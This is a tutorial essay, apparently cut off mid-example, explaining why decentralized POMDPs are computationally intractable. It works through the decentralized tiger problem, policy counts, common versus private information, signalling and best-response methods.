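# Why decentralized POMDPs are intractable: private information and the common-information reduction

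## Planning with one agent and with several

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of several agents, such as search robots, networked sensors, or packet routers, that work toward one goal with different information. Each agent must choose its actions based only on its own observations. The planning problem is to find, before the agents start acting, the instructions for each agent that together maximize the team's expected reward.

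No efficient algorithm solves decentralized POMDPs in the worst case, even for two agents. Although one can rewrite the problem exactly as one for a single fictitious coordinator, and planning for a single decision-maker is much better understood, the problem is still hard. The reason depends on which data the agents hold in common and which data each agent holds alone.

The problem is older than AI planning. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, trace it to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who studied organizations whose members each decide on partial information, a subject called team theory. Hans Witsenhausen brought it into control theory in the early 1970s by studying systems that several controllers steer over time. AI researchers, who call controllers agents, arrived at the same problem by adding agents to their models of a single planner. Bernstein, Givan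 and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, named the Dec-POMDP and proved how hard it is to solve.

### One agent

The simplest model in the family is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent acts in an environment that it can see completely. At each step, the agent observes the current state $s$, picks an action $a$ and earns a reward $R(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The process runs for $h$ steps, called the horizon, and the goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

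The state of an MDP contains everything about the past that matters, so a policy can be a set of tables, one per step, that map states to actions. Dynamic programming finds the best tables by working backward. It finds the best final action for each state, then the best second-to-last action given the value of the final step, and so on to the start.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. After taking action $a$ and reaching state $s'$, it receives an observation $o$, which has probability $O(o\mid a,s')$ and may be wrong or incomplete. A single observation is rarely enough to act on, so in principle the policy must depend on the agent's full history of actions and observations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

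Fortunately a single agent never needs the history itself. It can keep a belief state $b$, the probability of each state given its history, and revise it by Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$ the new belief is

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid a,s')\,\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability that the environment has moved to $s'$. The factor in front of it weights that prediction by how likely the observation is in $s'$, and the denominator, the numerator summed over all $s'$, makes the probabilities add up to one.

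An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other, each arrangement equally likely. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After one sound from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. After two, it is 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. One sound from each side, in either order, brings the belief back to 0.5. The belief depends only on the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, so ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 different histories but only 11 different beliefs.

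Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, credit Åström (1965) with showing that the agent loses nothing by this compression. The reasoning is short. An action's expected reward depends on the history only through the probabilities of the states, and the same goes for the chance of each possible next observation. The next belief then follows from the current belief, the action and the observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects, whatever the agent does next. So the POMDP is itself an MDP whose states are beliefs, and dynamic programming works on it. With $V_t(b)$ for the best expected reward from step $t$ onward,

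$$V_t(b)=\max_{a}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t+1}(b')\Big].$$

This new MDP has a continuum of states, and POMDPs are themselves hard to solve. But the equation has a property that Mahajan and Mannan single out as critical. Given the agent's actions and observations, its expected future reward does not depend on the policy that produced those actions. The agent can therefore choose the best action for each belief separately, however it reached that belief. A member of a team generally cannot do this, which is a major reason Dec-POMDPs are hard.

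### Several agents

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, build the model from these parts:

- a number $n$ of agents;
- a finite set $S$ of states, with an initial distribution $b_0$ over them;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions and a finite set $\Omega_i$ of observations;
- a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$, where $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is now the joint action, one component per agent;
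- an observation function $O(o\mid a,s')$, which gives the probability of the joint observation $o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$;
- one reward function $R(s,a)$ for the whole team;
- a horizon $h$.

A decentralized POMDP with $n=1$ is a POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues defined the model for two agents, and two are enough to produce the full difficulty.

Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, describe the order of events within a step. All agents act at once, and the team earns $R(s,a)$. The state changes, and then each agent $i$ receives its own component $o_i$. It does not see the other agents' observations or actions. In the standard model it does not see the reward either, because, as Oliehoek and colleagues explain, a reward can carry information about the state, and the model should put all the information an agent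 has into its observations.

An agent's private history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. The usual assumption is perfect recall, meaning that the agent forgets none of it. A policy $\pi_i$ for agent $i$ maps each possible private history to an action, and a joint policy $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ consists of one policy per agent. Its value is the expected total reward

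$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi,b_0\Big].$$

A team optimum is a joint policy with the highest possible value. At least one team optimum is deterministic, so the planner can ignore policies that randomize. Deterministic policies are also shorter to write down. An agent that follows one can work out its past actions from its observations, so its policy only has to map observation sequences to actions.

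Computing the value of one given joint policy is mechanical. Write $\vec o$ for the observation sequences of all agents so far and $\pi(\vec o)$ for the joint action that results when each agent applies its policy to its own sequence. Then

$$V^{\pi}_t(s,\vec o)=R(s,\pi(\vec o))+\sum_{s'}\sum_{o}T(s'\mid s,\pi(\vec o))\,O(o\mid \pi(\vec o),s')\,V^{\pi}_{t+1}(s',(\vec o,o)),$$

with $V^{\pi}_h=0$. The recursion runs over joint histories, which no agent ever sees. A planner can still enumerate them in advance, because it knows all the probabilities.

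In a Dec-POMDP, "execution is distributed but planning is centralized", as Nair, Tambe and colleagues write in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*. Somebody with the complete model computes the joint policy beforehand and gives each agent its part. During execution, every agent knows the others' policies but not what they have observed. Because the agents share one reward, they have nothing to bargain over and none gains by misleading another. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, equates a Dec-POMDP with a partially observable stochastic game in which all players receive the same payoff. He also distinguishes planning from learning, where agents must discover an unknown model by trial. In a Dec-POMDP, everyone knows the transition, observation and reward functions from the start. The remaining difficulty is choosing policies that work together when each will run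 on data the other agents lack.

### The decentralized tiger problem

In 2003 Nair and colleagues adapted the two-door puzzle for two agents. Their version is small enough to work through by hand and has been a standard test ever since. Karabulut and Braun (2026) use it in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* to compare ways of compressing the model, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) includes a variant among its benchmarks.

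The state is the tiger's position, left or right, with probability 0.5 each at the start. Each agent has three actions (open the left door, open the right door, listen) and two observations (a sound from the left, a sound from the right). If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225, both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they hear different things with probability 0.255. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position resets to left or right with equal probability, each agent's next observation is independently left or right with equal probability, and the process continues. An agent that was listening cannot tell that its partner opened a door, so it does not know whether its earlier observations are still informative.

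The rewards are those of Nair and colleagues' first reward table:

| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One opens left, the other listens | −101 | +9 |
| One opens right, the other listens | +9 | −101 |

Each agent that listens adds −1 to the team's reward. Opening the treasure's door adds 10 if one agent opens it while the other listens, and 20 if both open it together. Opening the tiger's door adds −100 in the first case and −50 in the second. These rewards favor agreement even when both agents are wrong. If one agent is about to open the tiger's door, the other does better to open the same door (−50) than to keep listening (−101) or to open the treasure's door (−100).

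In one joint policy for horizon 3, both agents follow the same rule. Each agent listens at the first step and again at the second, whatever it heard first. At the third step, it opens the door away from the sound if both sounds it heard came from the same side, and otherwise listens again. Aras and Dutech write such a policy as a table with seven entries, one for each observation sequence an agent may have when it acts, namely the empty sequence, two of length one, and four of length two.

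Suppose the tiger is on the left. At the third step each agent opens the right door with probability 0.7225, opens the left door with probability 0.0225 and listens with probability 0.255, independently of its partner. Both take the treasure with probability 0.522, and one takes it while the other listens with probability 0.368. Weighting the reward for each combination of actions by its probability gives an expected reward of 9.19 for the third step. The four earlier acts of listening reduce this by 4, so the policy's expected total reward is 5.19, which is a team optimum for three steps. The largest loss comes from the 3 percent of cases in which the agents open different doors, which lower the expected reward by 3.25. Each agent is 97 percent sure of the tiger's position whenever it opens a door, but it cannot check whether its partner heard the same two sounds.

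### Common and private information

How much better the two agents could do depends on what they may tell each other. Mahajan and Mannan call the specification of which agent knows what, and when, the information structure. Any such structure splits what an agent knows during execution into two parts. The common information $C$ is the data that every agent has and keeps. The private information $P_i$ is whatever else agent $i$ knows. Every agent also knows the model and the joint policy, but these are fixed in advance, so $C$ and $P_i$ cover only the observations and actions that accumulate during execution.

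At one extreme, the agents share everything immediately. $C$ then contains all observations and actions so far, and $P_i$ is empty. All agents can compute the same belief over the state, so the team is in effect one agent solving a POMDP. The state may still be uncertain even given the pooled observations. At the other extreme, the agents share nothing, so $C$ is empty and $P_i$ is agent $i$'s whole private history, which gets longer at every step. This is the plain Dec-POMDP defined above. Sharing with a delay of $k$ steps is an intermediate case. $C$ then holds all agents' observations and actions up to $k$ steps ago, and $P_i$ holds agent $i$'s own observations and actions since then. $C$ keeps growing, while $P_i$ stays at a fixed size.

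The tiger problem with horizon 3 shows what these differences are worth. The sensors and rewards are the same in every row.

| Sharing | Common information at the third step | Private information of agent $i$ | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | all four sounds | none | 13.02 |
| One step late | the first pair of sounds | its own second sound | 8.82 |
| None | none | both of its own sounds | 5.19 |

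In all three cases the agents listen twice, so including their actions would add no information to the table. With immediate sharing, the agents count all four sounds and open the same door unless the count is tied, so they always act alike. With a one-step delay, they decide using only the first pair of sounds. If those two sounds agree, both agents open the door opposite the sounds, and if not, both listen. Each agent ignores its own second sound, even when it points the other way. If an agent acted on that sound, it would sometimes listen while its partner opened a door, and the loss from that would outweigh the gain from the extra evidence.

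## How many policies there are, and why the number alone explains little

An obvious explanation for why Dec-POMDPs are hard is that they have too many joint policies to search. In the tiger problem with horizon 3, an agent's policy is a table with seven entries. Each entry is one of three actions, so each agent has $3^7=2{,}187$ policies. Either agent's table can be paired with any of the other's, so there are $2{,}187^2=4{,}782{,}969$ joint policies.

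The general formula follows the same steps. Before its first action, an agent has received no observations, so it has one possible observation sequence, the empty one. Before its second action it has $|\Omega_i|$ possible sequences, before its third $|\Omega_i|^2$, and so on. Over $h$ steps, agent $i$ therefore needs an action for each of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}|\Omega_i|^t=\frac{|\Omega_i|^h-1}{|\Omega_i|-1}$$

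sequences, provided it has at least two possible observations. The number of deterministic joint policies is the product over agents

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}|A_i|^{\frac{|\Omega_i|^h-1}{|\Omega_i|-1}}.$$

The number of deterministic policies is doubly exponential in the horizon $h$, which appears in an exponent of an exponent. This count leaves out randomized policies, but none of them can do better than the best deterministic policy, because the value of each is a weighted average of the values of deterministic ones.

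The formula also leaves out the agent's own past actions, which would enlarge the tables without adding any new behavior. In the tiger problem with horizon 3, an agent has $1+6+36=43$ possible histories of actions and observations, because each past step could have gone six ways (three actions times two sounds). But a deterministic policy fixes the first action, and the second action given the first sound, so the agent can reach only seven of the 43 histories. Two tables that differ only in the other 36 entries produce the same behavior. Counting all tables with 43 entries gives $3^{43}$, or about $3\times10^{20}$, and includes every distinct behavior $3^{36}$ times.

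Published counts differ depending on whether histories include actions. For two actions, two observations and horizon 3, Garrido-Merchán gives 16,384 joint policies for two agents in one example, which is $(2^7)^2$. In another, he gives $2^{21}$ policies, about two million, for a single agent with the same numbers of actions and observations, because he includes actions in the histories. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one counts distinct behaviors. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that observation histories may be insufficient if the agent randomizes, because it cannot deduce from them which action it drew.

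For the tiger problem, the formula gives the following numbers. The last column is the time a computer would need to evaluate every joint policy, under the assumptions explained below.

| Horizon | Observation sequences per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | under a microsecond |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 | 7 microseconds |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 | 0.2 seconds |
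| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 13 months |
| 5 | 31 | about 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 3.8 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁵ years |

Each row can be computed from the one above it. A policy for $h+1$ steps consists of a first action and, for each observation that may follow, a policy for the remaining $h$ steps. With two observations, adding one step squares the number of joint policies and multiplies the result by nine.

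Adding an agent increases the number of joint policies less than adding a step. A third agent in the horizon-3 problem multiplies the count by 2,187, to about $10^{10}$, whereas a fourth step raises it to $2\times10^{14}$. Karabulut and Braun reduce the growth from extra agents further when the agents fall into a few groups whose members are interchangeable, because then it matters only how many agents in a group follow each policy, not which ones. Ten interchangeable agents with 27 policies each, as in the tiger problem with horizon 2, have $27^{10}$ joint policies, again about $2\times10^{14}$, but only 254 million ways to divide the agents among the policies. Karabulut and Braun prove that, with the horizon and the number of groups fixed, the count grows only polynomially with the number of agents. The number of policies per agent still grows as fast with the horizon as before.

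### Trying every policy, and what is proved

The simplest algorithm evaluates every joint policy and keeps the best. To evaluate a policy, the recursion computes one number for each pair of a state and a joint observation sequence. In the tiger problem with horizon 3, there are $1+4+16=21$ joint sequences and two states, so the recursion computes 42 numbers per policy and about 200 million for all the policies. The times in the table assume a computer that computes a billion of these numbers per second. A computer a thousand times faster would finish horizon 4 in about ten hours, but would still need $8\times10^{12}$ years for horizon 5.

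The number of states has little effect on the computation that brute-force search requires. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) note in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* that it affects only the time needed to evaluate each policy, which grows linearly with the number of states. The number of policies does not depend on the transition function or the reward function.

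The number of joint policies alone does not determine whether a problem is hard. Suppose the sensors in the tiger problem are useless, so that each agent hears the tiger on the correct side only half the time. There are still 4,782,969 joint policies for three steps, but the best is to listen at every step, for a total of −6. If the sensors are perfect instead, both agents know the tiger's position after listening once. They can listen twice and then open the right door together, for a total of 16, and no joint policy does better. Neither case requires a search to find the team optimum. At an accuracy of 0.85, there are just as many joint policies, but the optimum is no longer obvious.

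The running time of brute force is only an upper bound on the difficulty, since a better algorithm might need far less computation. To show that a problem is hard, one has to prove something about every possible algorithm, including those that never list policies. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues did this for Dec-POMDPs by proving that they are at least as hard as every problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can guess a solution and check it in exponential time. It follows unconditionally that no algorithm solves all Dec-POMDPs in time polynomial in the size of the problem's full description. If, as most complexity theorists believe, NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, then the worst cases take more than exponential time. This would still not prove that they take doubly exponential time, because there are growth rates in between.

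All of this concerns the worst case. Oliehoek, Spaan and their co-authors report that their search algorithm solved many benchmark problems at far longer horizons than doubly exponential growth in computation would allow. Seuken and Zilberstein had earlier judged that algorithms of this family could handle a horizon at most one step longer than brute force could.

An algorithm can do better than enumerating joint policies partly because those policies have parts in common. Aras and Dutech formulate the problem as a mathematical program whose variables refer to individual histories rather than policies. For the tiger problem with horizon 3, each agent has only $3+18+108=129$ sequences of alternating actions and observations that end in an action, and each sequence belongs to many joint policies. The program's size grows exponentially with the horizon, not doubly exponentially. Solving it can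 still take time exponential in its size, so the worst-case time is still doubly exponential in the horizon.

### A single planner has more policies and an easier problem

A comparison with a single agent is stronger evidence against explaining the difficulty by the number of policies. Suppose one planner hears the sounds of both agents and chooses both actions, as it could if the agents shared everything immediately. At horizon 3 it must choose one of nine joint actions for each of 21 joint observation sequences, so it has $9^{21}$ policies, or about $1.1\times10^{20}$. These include all of the team's joint policies, which are the ones where each agent's action depends only on that agent's own sounds. The team has about one joint policy for every $2\times10^{13}$ of the planner's.

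Yet the planner's problem can be solved by hand. As in the single-agent problem, the planner's belief depends only on $d$, the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right since a door was last opened. At the third step, $d$ can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4.

The calculation starts at the last step. If $d=0$, the best joint action is for both agents to listen, which earns −2. If $d$ is 2 or −2, the planner is 97 percent sure of the tiger's position, and having both agents open the other door earns 17.886 on average. If $d$ is 4 or −4, the same choice earns 19.932.

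At the second step, after two sounds from the left, opening the right door earns 17.886 but resets the tiger. The best last action is then to listen, for a total of 15.886. Listening at the second step instead gives a reward of −2 and moves $d$ to 4 with probability 0.701, to 0 with probability 0.044, or leaves it at 2 with probability 0.255. Weighting the last-step values by these probabilities and adding the −2 gives a total of 16.453, so listening is better. If the first two sounds disagreed, listening is again best and is worth 10.815.

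At the first step, listening earns −2, and the two sounds agree with probability 0.745. The planner's best expected reward is therefore $-2+0.745\times16.453+0.255\times10.815=13.02$, the figure given earlier for immediate sharing.

The planner had to compare the two actions, worth 16.453 and 15.886, only once, because the reward on this branch does not depend on what the planner would do if the first two sounds disagreed. Brute force would compare them again for each of the $9^{20}$ ways of filling in the rest of the table. Backward induction fills in each entry separately, and it also treats all histories that lead to the same belief as one.

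| Horizon | Policies of the single planner | Action values it computes by backward induction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 59,049 | 36 |
| 3 | about 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 81 |
| 4 | about 1.3 × 10⁸¹ | 144 |
| 5 | about 2.5 × 10³²⁵ | 225 |

The numbers in the last column are so small because the tiger problem has only $2t+1$ distinct beliefs after $t$ steps, with nine joint actions to compare at each. In other POMDPs, every history may lead to a different belief. Even then, the planner at horizon 5 would have to go through about 1.7 million histories of joint actions and observations, far fewer than the $10^{325}$ policies.

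Kaelbling et al. (1998) use the same independence between branches to plan for all starting beliefs at once. They represent each policy as a tree, with an action at the root and a smaller tree for each observation that may follow. If a smaller tree is not the best choice at any belief, they discard it before building larger ones. This is safe because, whatever belief the agent reaches, one of the remaining trees is at least as good, and substituting it changes nothing elsewhere in the policy. Every tree might be the best at some belief, leaving none to discard, but Kaelbling et al. find that this is rare.

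So a single planner's running time grows with the number of histories, which is exponential in the horizon, and not with the number of policies, which is doubly exponential. The planner can explore the histories one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and the best values found along it, so its memory grows only polynomially. This places finite-horizon POMDPs in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that they are among the hardest problems in that class. Every problem in PSPACE can be solved in exponential time, but Dec-POMDPs cannot if NEXP is larger than EXP.

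Policy counts are a common way to convey these results, but a large count does not by itself make a problem hard. Amato compares the counts for MDPs, POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs to give intuition for why each model is harder than the one before, while cautioning that the best algorithms do not enumerate policies. An MDP with 100 states and four actions has $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible tables for a single step, yet dynamic programming finds the best one by computing 400 action values. The formulas for POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs have the same form, and the count is larger for the POMDP, whose planner sees every agent's observations, even though the Dec-POMDP is harder.

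Garrido-Merchán goes further and calls such numbers "the content of the NEXP-hardness". In a later example he comes closer to the real difference, which he describes as the step from enumerating histories to enumerating functions of histories. But a single agent's policy is also a function of histories. A single planner avoids enumerating these functions because it can choose the action for one history at a time.

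When agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left, its partner may have heard it on the left or on the right. A single planner who sees both observations can choose a different joint action for each case, but agent 1 has to act the same way in both because it cannot tell them apart. The team therefore cannot choose its joint action separately for each joint history. The planner's problem and the team's problem both have doubly exponentially many policies, so the difference in difficulty has to come from this constraint.

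## Why each agent's best action depends on the other's whole policy

A single planner that is unsure of the state can choose its best action from its belief, but an agent on a team also needs to know the other agent's policy. Suppose that both agents in the tiger problem have listened twice and that agent 1 heard the tiger on the left both times, so it is 97 percent sure that the tiger is there. If agent 2's policy is to listen at the third step whatever it has heard, agent 1 does best to open the right door, which earns 5.68 on average, against −2 for listening. If agent 2's policy is instead to open the left door whatever it has heard, agent 1's belief about the tiger is the same, but it now does best to open the left door, which earns −47.89 on average, against −97.68 for listening and −100 for opening the right door.

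Agent 1 could predict its partner's action here because its partner acted the same way after every history. Usually the partner's action depends on sounds that only the partner has heard. Agent 1 must then consider every history its partner might have and the action its partner's policy prescribes for each.

### One private bit each

A smaller problem shows this dependence without the doors and the noise. Agent 1 receives a bit $x$ and agent 2 a bit $y$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. Neither agent sees the other's bit. Agent 1 answers with a bit $a$ and agent 2 with a bit $b$, and the team scores 1 if

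$$a\oplus b = x\wedge y,$$

and 0 otherwise. The left side, the XOR of the answers, is 1 when they differ. The right side is 1 when $x$ and $y$ are both 1. So the agents must give different answers if both bits are 1 and the same answer in the other three cases. Physicists study this as the CHSH game. It fits the Dec-POMDP model with the pair $(x,y)$ as the state and one idle step before the answers, during which the agents receive their bits.

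An agent has four deterministic policies: always answer 0, always answer 1, repeat its bit, or answer the opposite of its bit. That makes 16 joint policies, with these expected scores:

| | Agent 2: 0 | Agent 2: 1 | Agent 2: $y$ | Agent 2: $1-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 1: 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Agent 1: $x$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Agent 1: $1-x$ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

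The best decentralized score is 3/4, and eight joint policies reach it. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be agent 1's answers to $x=0$ and $x=1$, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be agent 2's answers to $y=0$ and $y=1$. No joint policy wins in all four cases, because this would require $a_0=b_0$, $a_0=b_1$, $a_1=b_0$ and $a_1\neq b_1$. The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Randomizing does not help, since it only averages the scores in the table. If the agents shared their bits, agent 1 could answer $x\wedge y$ while agent 2 answered 0, and the team would always score 1.

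Suppose agent 1 has received $x=1$. It now wins if $a\oplus b=y$. The table gives its probability of winning with each answer.

| Agent 2's policy | Agent 1 answers 0 | Agent 1 answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| always 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $y$ | 1 | 0 |
| $1-y$ | 0 | 1 |

If agent 2 repeats its bit, agent 1 should answer 0, and if agent 2 answers the opposite of its bit, agent 1 should answer 1. A wrong choice always loses. Agent 1 can't choose using only its belief about the state, because it believes $y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every row. Knowing how often agent 2 gives each answer would not be enough either, because agent 2 answers 1 half the time under both of the last two policies. Agent 1 needs to know how agent 2's answer depends on $y$, which means knowing both $b_0$ and $b_1$, although agent 2 will use only one of them.

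Agent 2's best answer to $y=1$ likewise depends on both $a_0$ and $a_1$. So the planner cannot choose any of the four answers before the others, whereas a planner who saw both bits could choose the answers for each pair $(x,y)$ separately.

### Beliefs that depend on a partner's past policy

With more than one step, even the belief about the state may depend on the partner's policy. The agent that listened twice and heard two sounds from the left is 97 percent sure of the tiger's position only if its partner also listened both times. If its partner's policy is to listen once and then open a door, the tiger's position resets during the second step and the second sound is noise, so the same actions and observations give a belief of 0.5.

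An agent can also use this dependence deliberately. Suppose the two-bit problem has an extra step in which agent 1 may switch on a light that agent 2 sees before they answer, and switching it on reduces the team's reward by $c$. Under the policy "switch it on if $x=1$", agent 2 learns $x$ whether the light is on or off. Agent 1 then answers 0, agent 2 answers $x\wedge y$, and the team earns $1-c/2$ on average, which is more than 3/4 if $c<1/2$. Choosing an action partly for what another agent can infer from it is called signalling.

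The meaning of an unlit light depends on agent 1's policy. If agent 1 never uses the switch, an unlit light leaves agent 2 with a belief of 0.5 about $x$. If agent 1 switches the light on when $x=0$, an unlit light means that $x=1$. Switching it on when $x=1$ instead works equally well, but both agents must use the same convention. If agent 1 follows one and agent 2 assumes the other, agent 2 always mistakes $x$ for its opposite. The team then wins only when $y=0$, for an average of $1/2-c/2$, which is worse than never using the light.

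Signalling breaks the backward induction used for single-agent problems, which needs beliefs that do not depend on the policy behind earlier actions. Here, agent 2's belief when it sees an unlit light depends on what agent 1 would have done if $x$ had the other value. The planner needs agent 1's switching policy for both values of $x$ to find agent 2's best answers, but to find the best switching policy, it needs to know how agent 2 would answer with the light on and with it off.

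Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, call the passing of information through observations indirect communication, which need not be deliberate. In their example, two robots move on a grid where some sites can host only one robot at a time, so a robot at such a site knows that the other is somewhere else. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding indirect communication or direct messages left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problems they studied.

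The best-known example of signalling is a two-step problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. Agent 1 sees a normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ and may shift it. Agent 2 sees the shifted number plus noise and estimates the shifted number. Together they try to minimize the expected sum of $k^2$ times the squared shift and the squared error of the estimate. With linear dynamics, a quadratic objective and Gaussian noise, a single agent with perfect recall has a linear optimal policy. Witsenhausen showed that for two agents a nonlinear policy can do better, for instance by moving the number to one of a few widely spaced values that agent 2 can tell apart despite the noise. The optimal policy remained unknown for decades. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly when linear policies are optimal.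 For $\sigma=5$, they are optimal only if $k$ is at least about 1.98, and the classic example has $k=0.2$. Below the boundary, no optimal policy for agent 1 has a "tame" description, so none can be written as finitely many polynomial pieces, for example. Simple policies may still come close to the optimum.

### Beliefs about the partner

If agent 2's policy is fixed, agent 1's problem becomes an ordinary POMDP, with a larger hidden state. Nair and colleagues include in it both the state of the environment and agent 2's observation history. Write $b(s,\vec o_2)$ for the probability agent 1 gives to state $s$ and history $\vec o_2$. After action $a_1$ and observation $o_1$, the belief becomes

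$$b'(s',(\vec o_2,o_2))=\frac{\sum_s b(s,\vec o_2)\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o_1,o_2\mid a,s')}{\Pr(o_1\mid b,a_1)},\qquad a=(a_1,\pi_2(\vec o_2)).$$

This is the single-agent update except that agent 2's policy $\pi_2$ now appears inside it, supplying the other half of the joint action. In the tiger problem, after both agents have listened once and agent 1 has heard a sound from the left, its belief has four entries:

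| | Agent 2 heard left | Agent 2 heard right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

From these, agent 1 can calculate the probability of each of agent 2's actions in each state, and so the expected reward of each of its own actions. The number of entries doubles with each further observation.

Much of what agent 2 has heard may no longer matter. For predicting its behavior, agent 1 needs to know only what agent 2 will do from now on. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, therefore replaced the partner's history with its remaining policy, a tree $q_2$. The multi-agent belief $b_1(s,q_2)$ is a joint distribution over the state and this tree. The expected reward of agent 1's own tree $q_1$ is

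$$V(b_1,q_1)=\sum_{s,q_2} b_1(s,q_2)\,V(s,q_1,q_2).$$

Given the multi-agent belief $b_1$, agent 1 can pick its best remaining policy without knowing anything else about the past. In the two-bit problem with $x=1$, agent 2's remaining policy is the answer it is about to give. If agent 2 repeats its bit, $b_1$ assigns probability 1/2 each to "$y=0$, answer 0" and "$y=1$, answer 1", and agent 1's best answer is 0. If agent 2 answers the opposite of its bit, $b_1$ assigns probability 1/2 each to "$y=0$, answer 1" and "$y=1$, answer 0", and agent 1's best answer is 1. A belief about $y$ alone is the same in both cases, so it can't determine agent 1's best answer.

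The algorithm of Hansen and colleagues uses these beliefs to discard policies. It starts at the last step and builds longer trees from shorter ones, as in the single-agent case. It discards one of agent 1's trees if, for every possible multi-agent belief, some other tree does at least as well. With fewer trees for agent 1, agent 2 has fewer possible beliefs, so the algorithm may then discard some of agent 2's trees. It alternates between the agents until it can discard nothing more, and at least one team optimum always remains.

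In an earlier version of the same work, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) tried the algorithm on two network nodes that share a radio channel and lose their messages if both send at once. Brute force ran out of memory after horizon 3. The algorithm reached horizon 4 and kept about 1 percent of the trees that brute force would have produced, but the number of trees still grew quickly with the horizon.

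The multi-agent belief does not remove the coupling between the agents, because the model does not determine the probabilities of agent 2's trees. Those come from agent 2's policy, which the planner has yet to choose and which should itself suit agent 1's. Until then, the algorithm can discard only trees that an agent can do without under every belief about its partner. The two-bit problem has no such trees. For example, if agent 2 is equally likely to always answer 0 or to repeat its bit, "always answer 0" is agent 1's only best policy, scoring 3/4 while the other three score 1/2 or less. Each of the other policies is likewise the only best one for some belief, so the algorithm has to compare all 16 joint policies.

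Each agent also computes its own belief from its own history, so there is no single shared $b$ on which to define a recursion like the one for POMDPs. A Dec-POMDP does have an equivalent belief-state MDP, but the belief in it is held by a fictitious coordinator who instructs all the agents at once. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues knew of no such MDP when they wrote their paper.

### Improving one agent at a time

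Since fixing one agent's policy turns the other's problem into a POMDP, a natural method is to optimize one agent's policy at a time. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) calls this the person-by-person approach. It starts with a guess for every agent's policy, replaces one agent's policy with the best response to the others, then does the same for the next agent, and stops when no agent can improve the result alone. The expected reward never falls, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process ends. Nair and colleagues' JESP algorithm works this way and finds each best response by dynamic programming over the belief described above.

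In the tiger problem with horizon 3, suppose both agents always listen, which earns −6. Agent 1's best response is to listen twice and then, if both sounds came from the same side, open the other door. With agent 2 still always listening, this raises the expected reward to −0.28. Agent 2's best response is then to adopt the same policy, which raises the expected reward to 5.19, the team optimum.

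From a different start, the method fails. Suppose that both agents open the left door at every step, whatever they hear. Agent 2's actions reset the tiger's position each time, so agent 1 never learns anything from its observations and faces the same choice at every step, with the tiger equally likely to be on either side. These are the expected rewards for one step:

| | Agent 2 listens | Agent 2 opens left |
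|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 listens | −2 | −46 |
| Agent 1 opens left | −46 | −15 |

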